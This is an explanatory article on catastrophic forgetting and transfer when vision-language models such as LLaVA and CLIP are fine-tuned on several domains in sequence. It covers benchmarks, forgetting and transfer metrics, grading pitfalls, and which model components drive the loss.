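# Adapting one vision-language model to several domains: catastrophic forgetting and transfer

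## Vision-language models, domains and fine-tuning

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text together. Developers first train it on a very large, mixed collection of images and text, which gives it general abilities such as recognising everyday objects, reading signs and answering questions about a photograph. They, or other people who download the model, often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection from one field, such as pathology or driving. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy in that field but can lower it elsewhere, and researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

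In *MLLM-CL*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7b, an openly available model that gives text answers to questions about images, on five fields in turn: satellite photographs, pathology slides, driving scenes, science diagrams and stock charts. They then tested the final model on questions from all five. After the first stage, the model answered 80.7% of the satellite questions correctly. Its score on those questions fell to 56.1% after the pathology stage, 35.0% after the driving stage and 26.8% by the end of the sequence, below the 32.3% it had scored before any of this training.

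### Contrastive and generative models

A contrastive model scores how well an image and a text match. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a separate network, the text encoder, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to compare every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

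A model trained in this way can classify images without any further training. Suppose someone wants to sort satellite photographs into forest, harbour and motorway. They write a short text for each class, pass the texts through the text encoder, and choose the class whose vector is most similar to that of the image. Radford and colleagues used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}" for this purpose. If $v$ is the image's vector, $u_c$ the text vector for class $c$, and $\tau$ a "temperature" that training also sets, the probability of class $c$ is

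$$P(c \mid \text{image}) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v,u_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v,u_j)/\tau)}$$

This is zero-shot classification, and zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on a task the model hasn't been fine-tuned for. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. That matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

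Small changes in the vectors can change the predicted class. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. With only two classes and the multiplier at that value, a similarity of 0.30 for "forest" and 0.25 for "harbour" gives "forest" a probability above 99%. If fine-tuning raises the second similarity to 0.31, the prediction becomes "harbour". All classes share the same two encoders, so training on one set of images can shift the scores for classes that never appeared in it.

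A generative vision-language model answers in text. Papers also call it a multimodal large language model (MLLM), a large multimodal model (LMM) or a large vision-language model (LVLM). *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the model family in the opening case. A LLaVA model has three parts, and an image passes through them in order.

The vision encoder, which is CLIP's image encoder, first produces one vector for each small square patch of the picture. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 uses the version of this encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels then give 576 vectors. A projector converts each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. The projector was a single matrix in the first LLaVA and is a small two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The language model receives the converted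 vectors in one sequence with the words of the question. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds the chosen token to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Fine-tuning on given answers, known as supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the correct answer more probable token by token. For $N$ examples, each with an image, a question and an answer $y$, the quantity to minimise is

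$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,l} \mid \text{image}_i, \text{question}_i, y_{i,<l}\right)$$

where $y_{i,<l}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $l$. The sum covers the examples in the current training set and no others. Consider two changes to the weights that improve pathology answers equally, one of which ruins the satellite answers while the other leaves them alone. If the training set holds only pathology slides, both changes lower the loss by the same amount.

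Developers differ in which of the three parts they train. Liu and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed throughout. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Alibaba trained all three parts of Qwen2.5-VL, a later model family, after giving the encoder its own CLIP-style training.

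Recent models still use this three-part design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a two-layer network that combines four neighbouring patch vectors into one, and a language model. Qwen3-VL also has a second path that carries features from several depths of the encoder directly into the language model's first three layers, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). Even Qwen3.5, which was trained on interleaved text, images and video instead of starting as a text-only model, still has a vision encoder, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

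### Domains, tasks and kinds of shift

A domain is a kind of input with its own images, questions and answer formats. Satellite photographs are one domain and pathology slides another. A task is one particular thing to do with such inputs, for instance counting the buildings in a satellite photograph or estimating the area of a field, so a domain usually contains several tasks. (Much of the literature uses "task" more loosely, for any stage in a training sequence.)

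The operating domain is the set of conditions under which a deployed model is meant to work. For a driving model, these would include the countries, cameras, weather and hours of the day. A high test score need not cover all these conditions. Zhao and colleagues took the training and test questions for each of their five domains from the same datasets, so the 80.7% on satellite questions applies to photographs much like those in training. It doesn't measure how well the model would do with a different satellite or another part of the world.

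A move from one domain to another can bring new images, new questions or new answer formats, and these cause different trouble.

Most people use "domain shift" to mean a change in the images. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, write it as $P(X_S) \neq P(X_T)$, meaning that inputs in the source and target domains follow different probability distributions. A stained tissue section, for example, looks very different from an ordinary photo. CLIP's zero-shot results were weak on satellite images, lymph-node tumours, German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. But Radford and colleagues doubted that a zero-shot test is fair for tumours, since almost anyone without training would fail it too.

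In the distance example, the difficulty probably comes more from the question than from the images. Street scenes are common on the internet, but captions that state how far away a car is are surely rare. A model can have seen many similar images and still lack practice with the kinds of questions used in the new domain.

Answer formats also differ between domains. In the five-domain case, a driving question may require a short sentence or coordinates, while every finance question requires an option letter or a yes or no. After fine-tuning on finance, the last stage in the sequence, Zhao and colleagues saw models answer with options that did not exist in the question. Driving accuracy was then 0.8%, compared with 15.6% before any fine-tuning. They counted a driving answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer, which a stray option letter would hardly ever do. Much of the drop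 may therefore come from answering in the wrong format, and the models may still have some knowledge of traffic scenes.

Contrastive models largely avoid the format problem because their answer is always one of the texts the user supplies. For them, a new domain means new class names instead of new questions. For generative models, a real change of domain tends to alter images, questions and formats together, so it is impossible to tell from a drop in accuracy alone which of them caused it.

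### Joint training and sequential fine-tuning

With the data of all domains in hand, a developer can mix them and train once. This is joint training, and it keeps examples of every domain in the loss. Sequential fine-tuning takes the domains one after another, each stage starting from the weights that the last one left:

$$\theta_t = \text{result of minimising } \mathcal{L}_t(\theta) \text{ from the starting point } \theta_{t-1}$$

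Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on domain $t$ alone. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard setting, in which only the current domain's data are available during each training stage. After each stage, the model is tested on questions from every domain it has been trained on so far, without domain labels.

Zhao and colleagues argue for sequential fine-tuning, despite its obvious risk, because retraining takes more computation. If five domains of equal size arrive one at a time, retraining on all the data so far at each arrival takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 domain-sized runs, while sequential fine-tuning takes 5. This argument is weak at the scale of their own experiment, where a stage took only about an hour and a half on eight A100 graphics processors, but it becomes serious for much larger models or when retraining must also include the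 general training data.

Guo and colleagues name storage and privacy as obstacles, and privacy seems the harder one. A hospital might allow training on its slides for the length of a project and then require their deletion, and spending more money would not recover them. Data can also arrive late. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning for VLMs*, note that robots and personal assistants receive data as an open-ended stream, so it can never all be collected before training begins.

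OpenAI released CLIP's weights and code but not its 400 million image-text training pairs. Anyone outside the company who fine-tunes CLIP on even one new domain is therefore already in the second stage of sequential training, without access to the data from the first.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and lets training change all of them. The result is a new model as large as the old one, and ten domains with a model each would mean ten full copies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices that multiply the vectors passing through. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

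$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the developer picks. $A$ condenses an incoming vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands these to the full output length, so the addition can change the output in at most $r$ independent directions, whatever the training data. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. In practice, a constant factor $\alpha/r$ scales the addition.

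Vectors inside the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 have 4,096 entries, so a square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or one trained weight for every 128 in the original matrix. At rank 128, the usual setting for LLaVA, they hold 1,048,576, about 6% of the matrix. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, a language model whose weights fill 350 gigabytes. By using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices, they reduced the file for one adapted version to 35 megabytes. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) confirms that LoRA remains a common way to fine-tune large models.

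A developer can add $BA$ to $W$ after training, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and can subtract it later to recover $W$. LoRA does not prevent forgetting, however, because while $BA$ is active, $W + BA$ processes every input, including inputs from domains that the latest training did not include. The satellite figures at the start of this section come from a model trained with ordinary LoRA.

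### Early work on catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting was known long before vision-language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the 1989 experiment with which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it. They trained a small network until it knew the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in network models of recognition memory, and found that further learning could make them worse at telling items they had studied from items they had not.

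Both papers suggested that networks forget because all their knowledge shares a single set of weights, and French stresses that this sharing also lets a network generalise to new inputs. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network which seemed to have lost everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, so some of the forgetting was shallow. McRae and Hetherington found that prior training on a random sample from a highly regular domain made the interference disappear. The five-domain case shows that pretraining on hundreds of millions of images is not enough to give this protection, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually.

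Researchers call this difficulty the stability-plasticity problem: a network must be plastic enough to learn new material and stable enough to retain the old. Freezing every weight preserves existing skills but prevents learning, while unrestricted training tends to allow learning but cause forgetting. The two do not simply trade off, because a model can do badly on both. The LoRA model of Zhao and colleagues had already lost most of its satellite skill when it reached the science stage, and it scored 25.6% on science questions immediately after training on them. The untouched original scored 35.6%, and a fresh LoRA module trained on science alone reached 50.2%. Longer training narrowed that gap but did not close it.

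## How forgetting and transfer are measured

Researchers record the results of sequential fine-tuning in an accuracy matrix. Each row represents the model after one training stage, each column represents one domain's test questions, and the entry $a_{t,j}$ is the accuracy on domain $j$ after stage $t$. Most published measures of forgetting are averages over some of these entries. Zhao and colleagues give the matrix for the plain LoRA model whose satellite score fell from 80.7% to 26.8%. The top row gives the original LLaVA model's scores, and all figures are percentages.

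| After training on | Satellite | Pathology | Driving | Science | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | 32.29 | 28.28 | 15.59 | 35.55 | 62.56 |
| Satellite | 80.72 | | | | |
| Pathology | 56.10 | 63.25 | | | |
| Driving | 34.96 | 34.75 | 51.81 | | |
| Science | 26.20 | 19.60 | 3.13 | 25.62 | |
| Finance | 26.75 | 25.76 | 0.79 | 18.69 | 70.44 |

The empty cells belong to domains that the model had not yet trained on.

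### Accuracy, forgetting and backward transfer

Final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row. With $T$ domains,

$$\text{Last}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

The trained model averages 28.49% on the five tests, compared with 34.85% for the original model, so by this measure training lowered performance overall. Only the finance score was higher after training.

The running average is the mean of the row means. Here the row means are 80.72, 59.68, 40.51, 18.64 and 28.49, which average 45.61. This average makes the model look better than it is, because the early rows cover only one or two domains, when the model has little to forget. The row means can also mislead. The rise from 18.64 to 28.49 at the last stage comes entirely from adding finance, on which even the original model did well. The other four domains averaged 18.00% after that stage, slightly less than before it.

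The forgetting measure compares each domain's final score with the highest score it reached at any earlier stage. In the form that Guo and colleagues describe, it is

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{t<T} a_{t,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

The sum leaves out the last domain, since no training came after it. The drops are 53.97 points for satellite, 37.49 for pathology, 51.02 for driving and 6.93 for science, and their mean is 37.35.

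Backward transfer uses the score right after a domain's own stage in place of the highest one:

$$\text{BWT}_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

A negative value means later training hurt the earlier domains, and a positive value means it helped them. The value for this model is −37.35, which equals the forgetting measure with its sign reversed because the model scored highest on each domain right after training on it.

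Neither number measures how much the model learned in the first place. Science adds less to the forgetting measure than any other domain, but only because the model was already weak at science straight after the science stage. A model with every weight frozen would have a forgetting score of zero. Final accuracy equals the mean of the diagonal, which reflects learning, plus $(T-1)/T$ times backward transfer, which reflects forgetting. Here that gives 58.37 − 0.8 × 37.35 = 28.49. A method that learns well and then forgets much of it can therefore reach the same final accuracy as one that learns little and keeps it.

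The choice of baseline matters just as much. Satellite accuracy ended 54.0 points below its peak but only 5.5 points below the original model. The larger drop is the loss to a developer who paid for the satellite training, and the smaller is the loss to a user who had relied on the original model and accepted the update. For driving, the drops are 51.0 and 14.8 points. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead reports retention, the percentage of the original zero-shot accuracy that remains. Calculated from the LLaVA figures, retention is 83% for satellite and 5% for driving.

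### Transfer to domains not yet trained

Because contrastive models can classify zero-shot, researchers can also fill the cells to the right of the diagonal. Each of these is the accuracy on a domain that training has not reached. Guo and colleagues average them as follows:

$$\text{ZT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=2}^{T}\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{t=1}^{k-1} a_{t,k}$$

The inner sum runs down one column, from the first stage to the one just before domain $k$, and the outer sum runs across the columns, skipping the first domain because no stage comes before it. If fine-tuning did not change the model's general ability, the result would equal the original zero-shot average over the remaining domains. If training on some domains helped with others, it would be higher. Individual scores have unequal weights. In a sequence of 11 datasets, the one score on the second dataset from before the model trains on it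 counts as much as the ten such scores on the eleventh combined.

Without these cells, the LLaVA matrix can't show how far science accuracy had fallen before science training began.

### One name for several quantities

"Last" and "Average" have at least three meanings. Guo and colleagues use Last for the mean of the bottom row and Avg for the running average. Zhao and colleagues use Last for a single cell of the bottom row and Average for the mean of one row. Their Average after the finance stage, 28.49%, is therefore what Guo and colleagues would call Last. On the most common benchmark for contrastive models, Avg is the mean of the whole square matrix, including the cells for datasets the model has not yet been trained on.

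The definition of "forgetting" varies as well. *CLASP* (2026), about a model that learns to draw ten new concepts one after another, applies three definitions to the same score matrices. One of them includes the final stage when finding the highest score, so forgetting can never be negative. By that definition, CLASP's own method forgot a little, even though its backward transfer was positive, which would normally mean that nothing was lost on average.

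Dong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond CLIP Generalization*, give new names to two existing quantities. They call the loss of earlier training domains "backward forgetting" and the loss of CLIP's original zero-shot ability "forward forgetting". Readers could easily mistake "forward forgetting" for the opposite of forward transfer, which usually means that earlier training helps with later tasks.

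Papers also start from different models and train for different lengths of time, so their forgetting scores are rarely directly comparable. *MCITlib* (2025) addresses this with a shared code library, which it uses to re-run eight methods for generative models on two common benchmarks.

### Benchmarks for contrastive models

*Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2023) introduced Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning (MTIL), in which a CLIP model trains on 11 image classification datasets in turn, with a total of 1,201 classes. The datasets cover aircraft models, textures, satellite photographs, flowers, food, handwritten digits, pets, cars, scenes and two general collections of objects. Dong and colleagues report that the original CLIP's accuracy ranges from 24.3% on aircraft to 89.0% on pets.

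Plain sequential fine-tuning on MTIL gave Zheng and colleagues these results:

| Measure | Original CLIP | After plain fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (datasets not yet trained) | 69.4 | 44.6 | −24.8 |
| Avg (all datasets, all stages) | 65.3 | 55.9 | −9.4 |
| Last (all datasets, final model) | 65.3 | 77.3 | +12.0 |

Plain fine-tuning appears to work when judged by Last alone. It improved the average score on the 11 datasets, although separate models fine-tuned on one dataset each reach a mean of 89.3%, according to Dong and colleagues. During the same run, the model's accuracy on datasets it had not yet been trained on fell by more than a third.

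Transfer does not cover the final model. Once the model has trained on the eleventh dataset, no untrained dataset is left, so the bottom row has no cell to the right of the diagonal. MTIL therefore does not measure the general ability of the final model, which is the one a developer would actually release. *C-CLIP* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes MTIL for ignoring CLIP's original performance. This is correct for the final model, although Transfer does track that performance through the earlier stages. The paper's own benchmark trains CLIP on eight sets of captioned images, including art, sketches and clothing. It then tests the model on ImageNet and five other classification sets outside the training sequence, and reports the drop from the original CLIP.

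MTIL is also narrow. Every task is classification, only one dataset comes from satellites, and none is medical. The first version gave the model the source dataset of each test image, information that a deployed system would often lack. Dong and colleagues note that later versions dropped this. Researchers still use MTIL. *Task-Specific Knowledge Improves Generalization* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports results on it and on X-TAIL, a harder setting that is "task-agnostic" by design.

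### Benchmarks for generative models

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made an early measurement of forgetting by testing generative models as image classifiers. They showed a model a picture and asked it to identify what was in it by choosing from a list of classes. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 then judged whether the answer matched the label. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and miniImagenet (photographs in 100 classes). The table gives accuracy for CLIP's image and text encoders together, for LLaVA-7b, which is built on that image encoder, and for LLaVA-7b after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. One epoch is one pass through the training data.

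| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.4 | 95.4 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-7b | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| Projector tuned, 1 epoch | 26.2 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 33.9 |
| Projector tuned, 3 epochs | 17.9 | 31.5 | 83.9 | 22.6 |
| Projector and LoRA, 1 epoch | 0.0 | 3.3 | 84.5 | 13.2 |
| Projector and LoRA, 3 epochs | 0.3 | 2.5 | 92.2 | 14.1 |

Zhai and colleagues stretch the term "catastrophic forgetting" when they apply it to the gap between CLIP and LLaVA. LLaVA's image encoder is the same frozen network, and its language model had never learned to name these classes from pictures, so there was no earlier score to lose. The lower rows are better evidence because they compare one model before and after training. Training the projector for one epoch improved the CIFAR-10 score and more than doubled the miniImagenet score, though neither dataset was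 in the training data. Two more epochs undid much of that gain. When LoRA also changed the language model, the CIFAR-10 score fell to almost nothing after one epoch. Transfer can evidently be positive early in a run and negative later, so a single measurement at the end can miss the early gain.

Zhao and colleagues describe CoIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) as the first benchmark for training generative models on a sequence of instruction datasets, but object that LLaVA's general fine-tuning had already included some of those datasets. Other researchers split a single dataset, VQAv2, into several stages and started from a LLaVA model that had not yet had general fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues consider both choices unrealistic because people usually adapt a finished model to data it was not trained on.

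The MLLM-CL benchmark has two tracks. The domain track is the five-stage sequence from satellite to finance. The ability track goes through reading text in images (OCR), mathematics and logic, visual perception, and operating on-screen interfaces. Its test questions come from different collections than its training data.

| Stage | Training data | Examples | Test data | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
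| Satellite | RSVQA | 60,000 | RSVQA | 10,000 |
| Pathology | PathVQA | 22,800 | PathVQA | 9,800 |
| Driving | DriveLM | 60,000 | DriveLM | 10,000 |
| Science | AI2D, SciVerse, MapQA, TQA | 33,400 | same four | 8,200 |
| Finance | StockQA | 60,000 | StockQA | 10,000 |
| Reading text | Monkey | 128,100 | OCRBench | 1,000 |
| Maths and logic | MathV360K, MAVIS | 526,100 | MathVista | 1,000 |
| Visual perception | CLEVR, TallyQA | 119,900 | CV-Bench | 800 |
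| Operating screens | ScreenQA, MultiUI, Screen2Words | 147,300 | MMTBench | 800 |

In the domain track, training makes more passes over smaller datasets, so that every stage involves roughly 60,000 training examples. The finance questions call for some caution because Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL write them from stock charts and machine-written Chinese captions, and had a smaller version of the same model check them. The test set has about 8,000 questions with four options and 2,000 yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 30%.

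Plain LoRA also did badly on the ability track. The score for visual perception, which is tested by counting objects, fell from 60.15% after its own stage to 27.16% after the stage on operating screens. Each test has only 800 to 1,000 questions, so random variation gives each score a margin of about three points either way. Maths accuracy went from 28.4% to 29.0% and then to 26.4%, and these changes are within that margin. Maths contributes a drop of 2.6 points to the forgetting measure and a drop of 2.0 points to backward transfer, but neither drop deserves much weight.

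MLLM-CL has no held-out benchmarks outside its training stages, so it can show that a model lost its pathology skill, but not whether the model still describes ordinary photographs as well as before.

### Data the model has already seen

If a test domain was part of earlier training, as with CoIN, the score before fine-tuning is already high. Backward transfer may then look mild because the model learned little in the new stage that it could later lose. Zhai and colleagues tested on a random fifth of the training images, so their 92.2% on CIFAR-100 partly reflects memorization. The losses on the other three datasets are unaffected because the model had not been fine-tuned on them.

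Experimenters can also test the wrong model by accident. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* points out that someone who trains a LoRA adapter and then tests an unmodified copy of CLIP will measure the pretrained model. The result would look like perfect retention.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Zhao and colleagues require an exact match for finance answers, whereas satellite, pathology and driving answers only have to contain the reference answer. Some columns of their matrix are therefore scored more strictly than others, and a way of answering learned in one domain can lower the score in another. In the ability track, text-reading accuracy was 31.1% after the text-reading stage, 2.1% after maths, 29.0% after visual perception and 10.8% at the end. The perception stage trained the model on counting, so it is unlikely to have retaught text reading from scratch. More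 likely, the model kept the skill throughout, and maths training had changed how it answered.

Zhai and colleagues tested how the choice of grader affects measured forgetting. After they fine-tuned LLaVA-7b on digits, it described a picture of an aeroplane with the words "The airplane is 8." GPT-3.5 marked such answers wrong, while a grader that used CLIP's text encoder to find the class name closest to the answer marked them right. When they tuned only the projector, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 56.7% to 9.3% with GPT-3.5 as the grader but rose from 68.1% to 80.9% with the CLIP grader.

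Both graders' judgments are reasonable, because the model could still recognise an aeroplane, but a user who asked for one word from a list would not have received it. Some of the wrong answers also show that the model had kept visual skill. After LoRA training on CIFAR-10, it labelled 95% of French bulldogs in miniImagenet "dog" and 75% of aircraft carriers "ship", the closest CIFAR-10 classes.

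In *SMoLoRA*, Wang, Che and colleagues treat lost visual understanding and lost ability to follow instructions as two kinds of forgetting. A tester can tell them apart by scoring the same answers under a strict rule and a lenient one and reporting both scores. Accuracy can also overstate what a model has retained. In *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026) describe models whose answers stay correct while their grounding in the image fails.

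### The order of the domains

Zhao and colleagues chose the order of their five domains at random and ran the domain track in that order only. Results from CLIP suggest that a different order could have changed the numbers considerably. *Select and Distill* (2024) reports results for eight training sequences. With plain fine-tuning, forgetting ranged across them from 9.8 to 20.1 points, and the loss of zero-shot accuracy ranged from 17.6 to 24.5 points. The sequence with the most forgetting had the smallest zero-shot loss.

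The ranking of methods can also change with the training order. On average, the method proposed in *Select and Distill* forgot 1.35 points and the older method of Zheng and colleagues forgot 3.58. In one of the eight sequences, however, the older method forgot slightly less, 1.41 points against 1.53. A gap of a point or two measured on a single order is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. *Boosting Continual Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports results on MTIL's second standard order, which starts with cars and ends with CIFAR-100. Testing a second order helps, but two orders give only a rough idea of how much results vary.

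### Similar domains and hidden losses

A test of general ability can understate forgetting when it resembles the training data. Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP itself on CIFAR-100. After five epochs, its accuracy had fallen from 95.4% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.5% to 62.6% on miniImagenet. After fifteen epochs, the scores were 85.9% and 46.6%. A developer who checked only CIFAR-10 would have missed most of the damage. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also can't serve as two separate checks, because models from the fine-tuning runs in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* ranked almost identically on both, with a rank correlation of 0.971.

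In *Don't Forget Why You Started*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem affects many published evaluations. They distinguish forgetting newly learned classes from forgetting what CLIP knew before. Existing tests, they write, either ignore the pretrained knowledge or average scores for it across datasets, some of which closely resemble the training data. Gains on those datasets then cancel out losses on the others.

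Their protocol, set out in RL-MIND's *DFA-MoE*, the code release for the paper, has these steps:

1. Measure the original CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a pool of datasets before any training.
2. Divide the classes of one dataset into groups and train on the groups in turn. The examples in the code split EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, into 5 groups and Oxford Flowers into 17.
3. Repeat the zero-shot tests after each group.
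4. Use the original, frozen CLIP to calculate how similar each training group is to each dataset in the pool.
5. Combine the results into one score, Similarity-Calibrated Retention, in which a dataset counts for less the more it resembles the training data.

The release lists 25 datasets, 22 of which can serve as the one to train on. The other three have only two classes each.

After five epochs on CIFAR-100, CLIP retained 96% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on miniImagenet, for a plain mean of 88%. If the weighting counted miniImagenet three times as much because it is less similar to CIFAR-100 (an illustrative ratio), the score would be 84%. The gap between the two scores would be larger if the pool contained many datasets similar to CIFAR-100. Kang and colleagues report that their evaluation reveals weaknesses in existing methods that ordinary averages hide.

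The weights depend on CLIP's measure of similarity. If CLIP places two kinds of image close together that a specialist would keep apart, the score will give less weight to a loss that the specialist cares about. Publishing the accuracy on each dataset next to the weighted score would let readers check for this.

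## What changes inside a model when it forgets

When a model's accuracy on satellite questions falls, training may have erased what the model had learned about satellite photographs, or it may have left that knowledge in place and changed how the model answers. The remedy depends on which happened. Erased knowledge comes back only with more satellite data, whereas a model that has started answering in the wrong way might recover after training on unrelated data.

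### Superficial and essential forgetting

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, distinguish superficial from essential forgetting. In superficial forgetting, the reply has the wrong form, such as box coordinates when the question asks for an option letter. In essential forgetting, the form is right but the content is wrong. A grader can't tell from coordinates whether the model could have chosen the right letter, so Chen and colleagues changed the training data instead of the scoring.

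One study trained LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA on the eight datasets of the CoIN benchmark in turn. For a second run, it converted a fifth of each dataset into other formats, so that every stage included yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, short answers, and brief and detailed explanations. A third run added RegLoRA, which penalizes changes to important weights. After each stage, RegLoRA marks the 2% of entries in the update $BA$ with the largest absolute values, and in later stages it penalizes any new update at those positions.

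| Training | Mean right after own stage | Final mean | Backward transfer | ScienceQA, final | ImageNet, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.21 | 41.59 | −28.62 | 54.05 | 41.25 |
| With varied formats | 68.13 | 47.88 | −20.26 | 74.45 | 39.30 |
| With varied formats and RegLoRA | 69.02 | 58.57 | −10.45 | 75.35 | 83.10 |

Varied formats removed 8.4 points of forgetting, a little under a third of the total. They accounted for almost all of the gain on ScienceQA, where the plain LoRA model had begun writing out an option's text instead of its letter. They didn't help on ImageNet, but RegLoRA then doubled the score there.

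Chen and colleagues treat the forgetting that remains after the format fix as lost knowledge. That probably overstates the loss, because a model can also be biased toward certain answers within a format. In one of their examples, a model just trained on ImageNet is asked about text in a picture and answers "Maillot", an ImageNet class, when the question called for a number. RegLoRA's penalty on weight changes would also limit this sort of bias, so the method's success doesn't prove that it prevented knowledge from being lost.

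### Which parts of the model cause the loss

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside a model when it forgets. They trained a model on five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering pathology questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. After each stage, they also tested it on eight held-out benchmarks covering diagrams, charts, scanned documents, everyday photographs and other material. The five training sets held 107,910 examples in total, and each run went through them once. They repeated the sequence while training different parts of the model and freezing the rest.

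Their choice of parts follows from how a language model computes its output. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their results to a running vector $r$ at each position in the sequence:

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the vector that attention adds in layer $l$, and $f^{(l)}$ is the vector that the MLP adds. After the last layer, a matrix converts the running vector into a score for every possible next token, so whatever a layer adds can make particular tokens more or less likely.

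Attention mostly routes information. Three of its matrices determine which other positions to draw on and what to copy from them, for example from an image patch to the word under construction. A fourth, the output projection, adds the result to the running vector. The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

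The gate and up matrices detect patterns in $x$. The function $\phi$ damps negative values, and $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry, giving one activation per pattern. Each column of the down projection $W_{\text{down}}$ is the vector the layer adds when the corresponding pattern is active. Earlier research on text-only models found that these columns favour groups of related tokens.

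Training on counting can alter the down projection so that ordinary patterns raise the score of number words. If the down projection stays frozen, training can still change which patterns are active, but each pattern pushes the output in the same direction as before. Attention's output projection also writes to the running vector, so the down projection doesn't determine the output alone.

The next table gives results for LLaVA-OneVision, a later LLaVA model with a 7-billion-weight language model, averaged over three orders of training on the five skills. "Learning" is the gain on each skill right after the model trains on it. Before training, the model averaged 43.9% on the five skills and 76.4% on the held-out benchmarks. All other figures are changes in percentage points.

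| Part trained | Learning | Later change on skills already trained | Final change, all five skills | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −25.9 | +9.2 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −0.5 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −0.8 | +1.7 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.5 | +13.0 | −23.3 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 | −2.3 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
| Attention without output projection | +14.9 | −0.5 | +14.5 | +0.2 |
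| Whole MLP | +31.1 | −19.5 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
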